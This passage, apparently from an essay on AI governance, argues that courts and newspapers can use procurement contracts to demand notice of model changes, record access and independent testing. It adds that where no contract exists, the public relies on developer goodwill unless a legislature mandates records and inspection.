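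Dependence on the developer is harder to fix from inside an institution. A court's logs can show which version of a model wrote a draft, but only the developer knows how it changed the model between versions. A large court system can use its contract to require the developer to give notice of changes, provide access to records and allow independent tests, and can buy elsewhere if the developer refuses. Newspapers that buy software could do the same, although a small paper would have less bargaining power. Mathematicians didn't commission OpenAI's proofs and the BBC didn't commission Apple's summaries, so neither had a contract to enforce. In such cases, the public depends on the company's goodwill unless a legislature requires the company to keep records and gives an independent body the right to inspect them.
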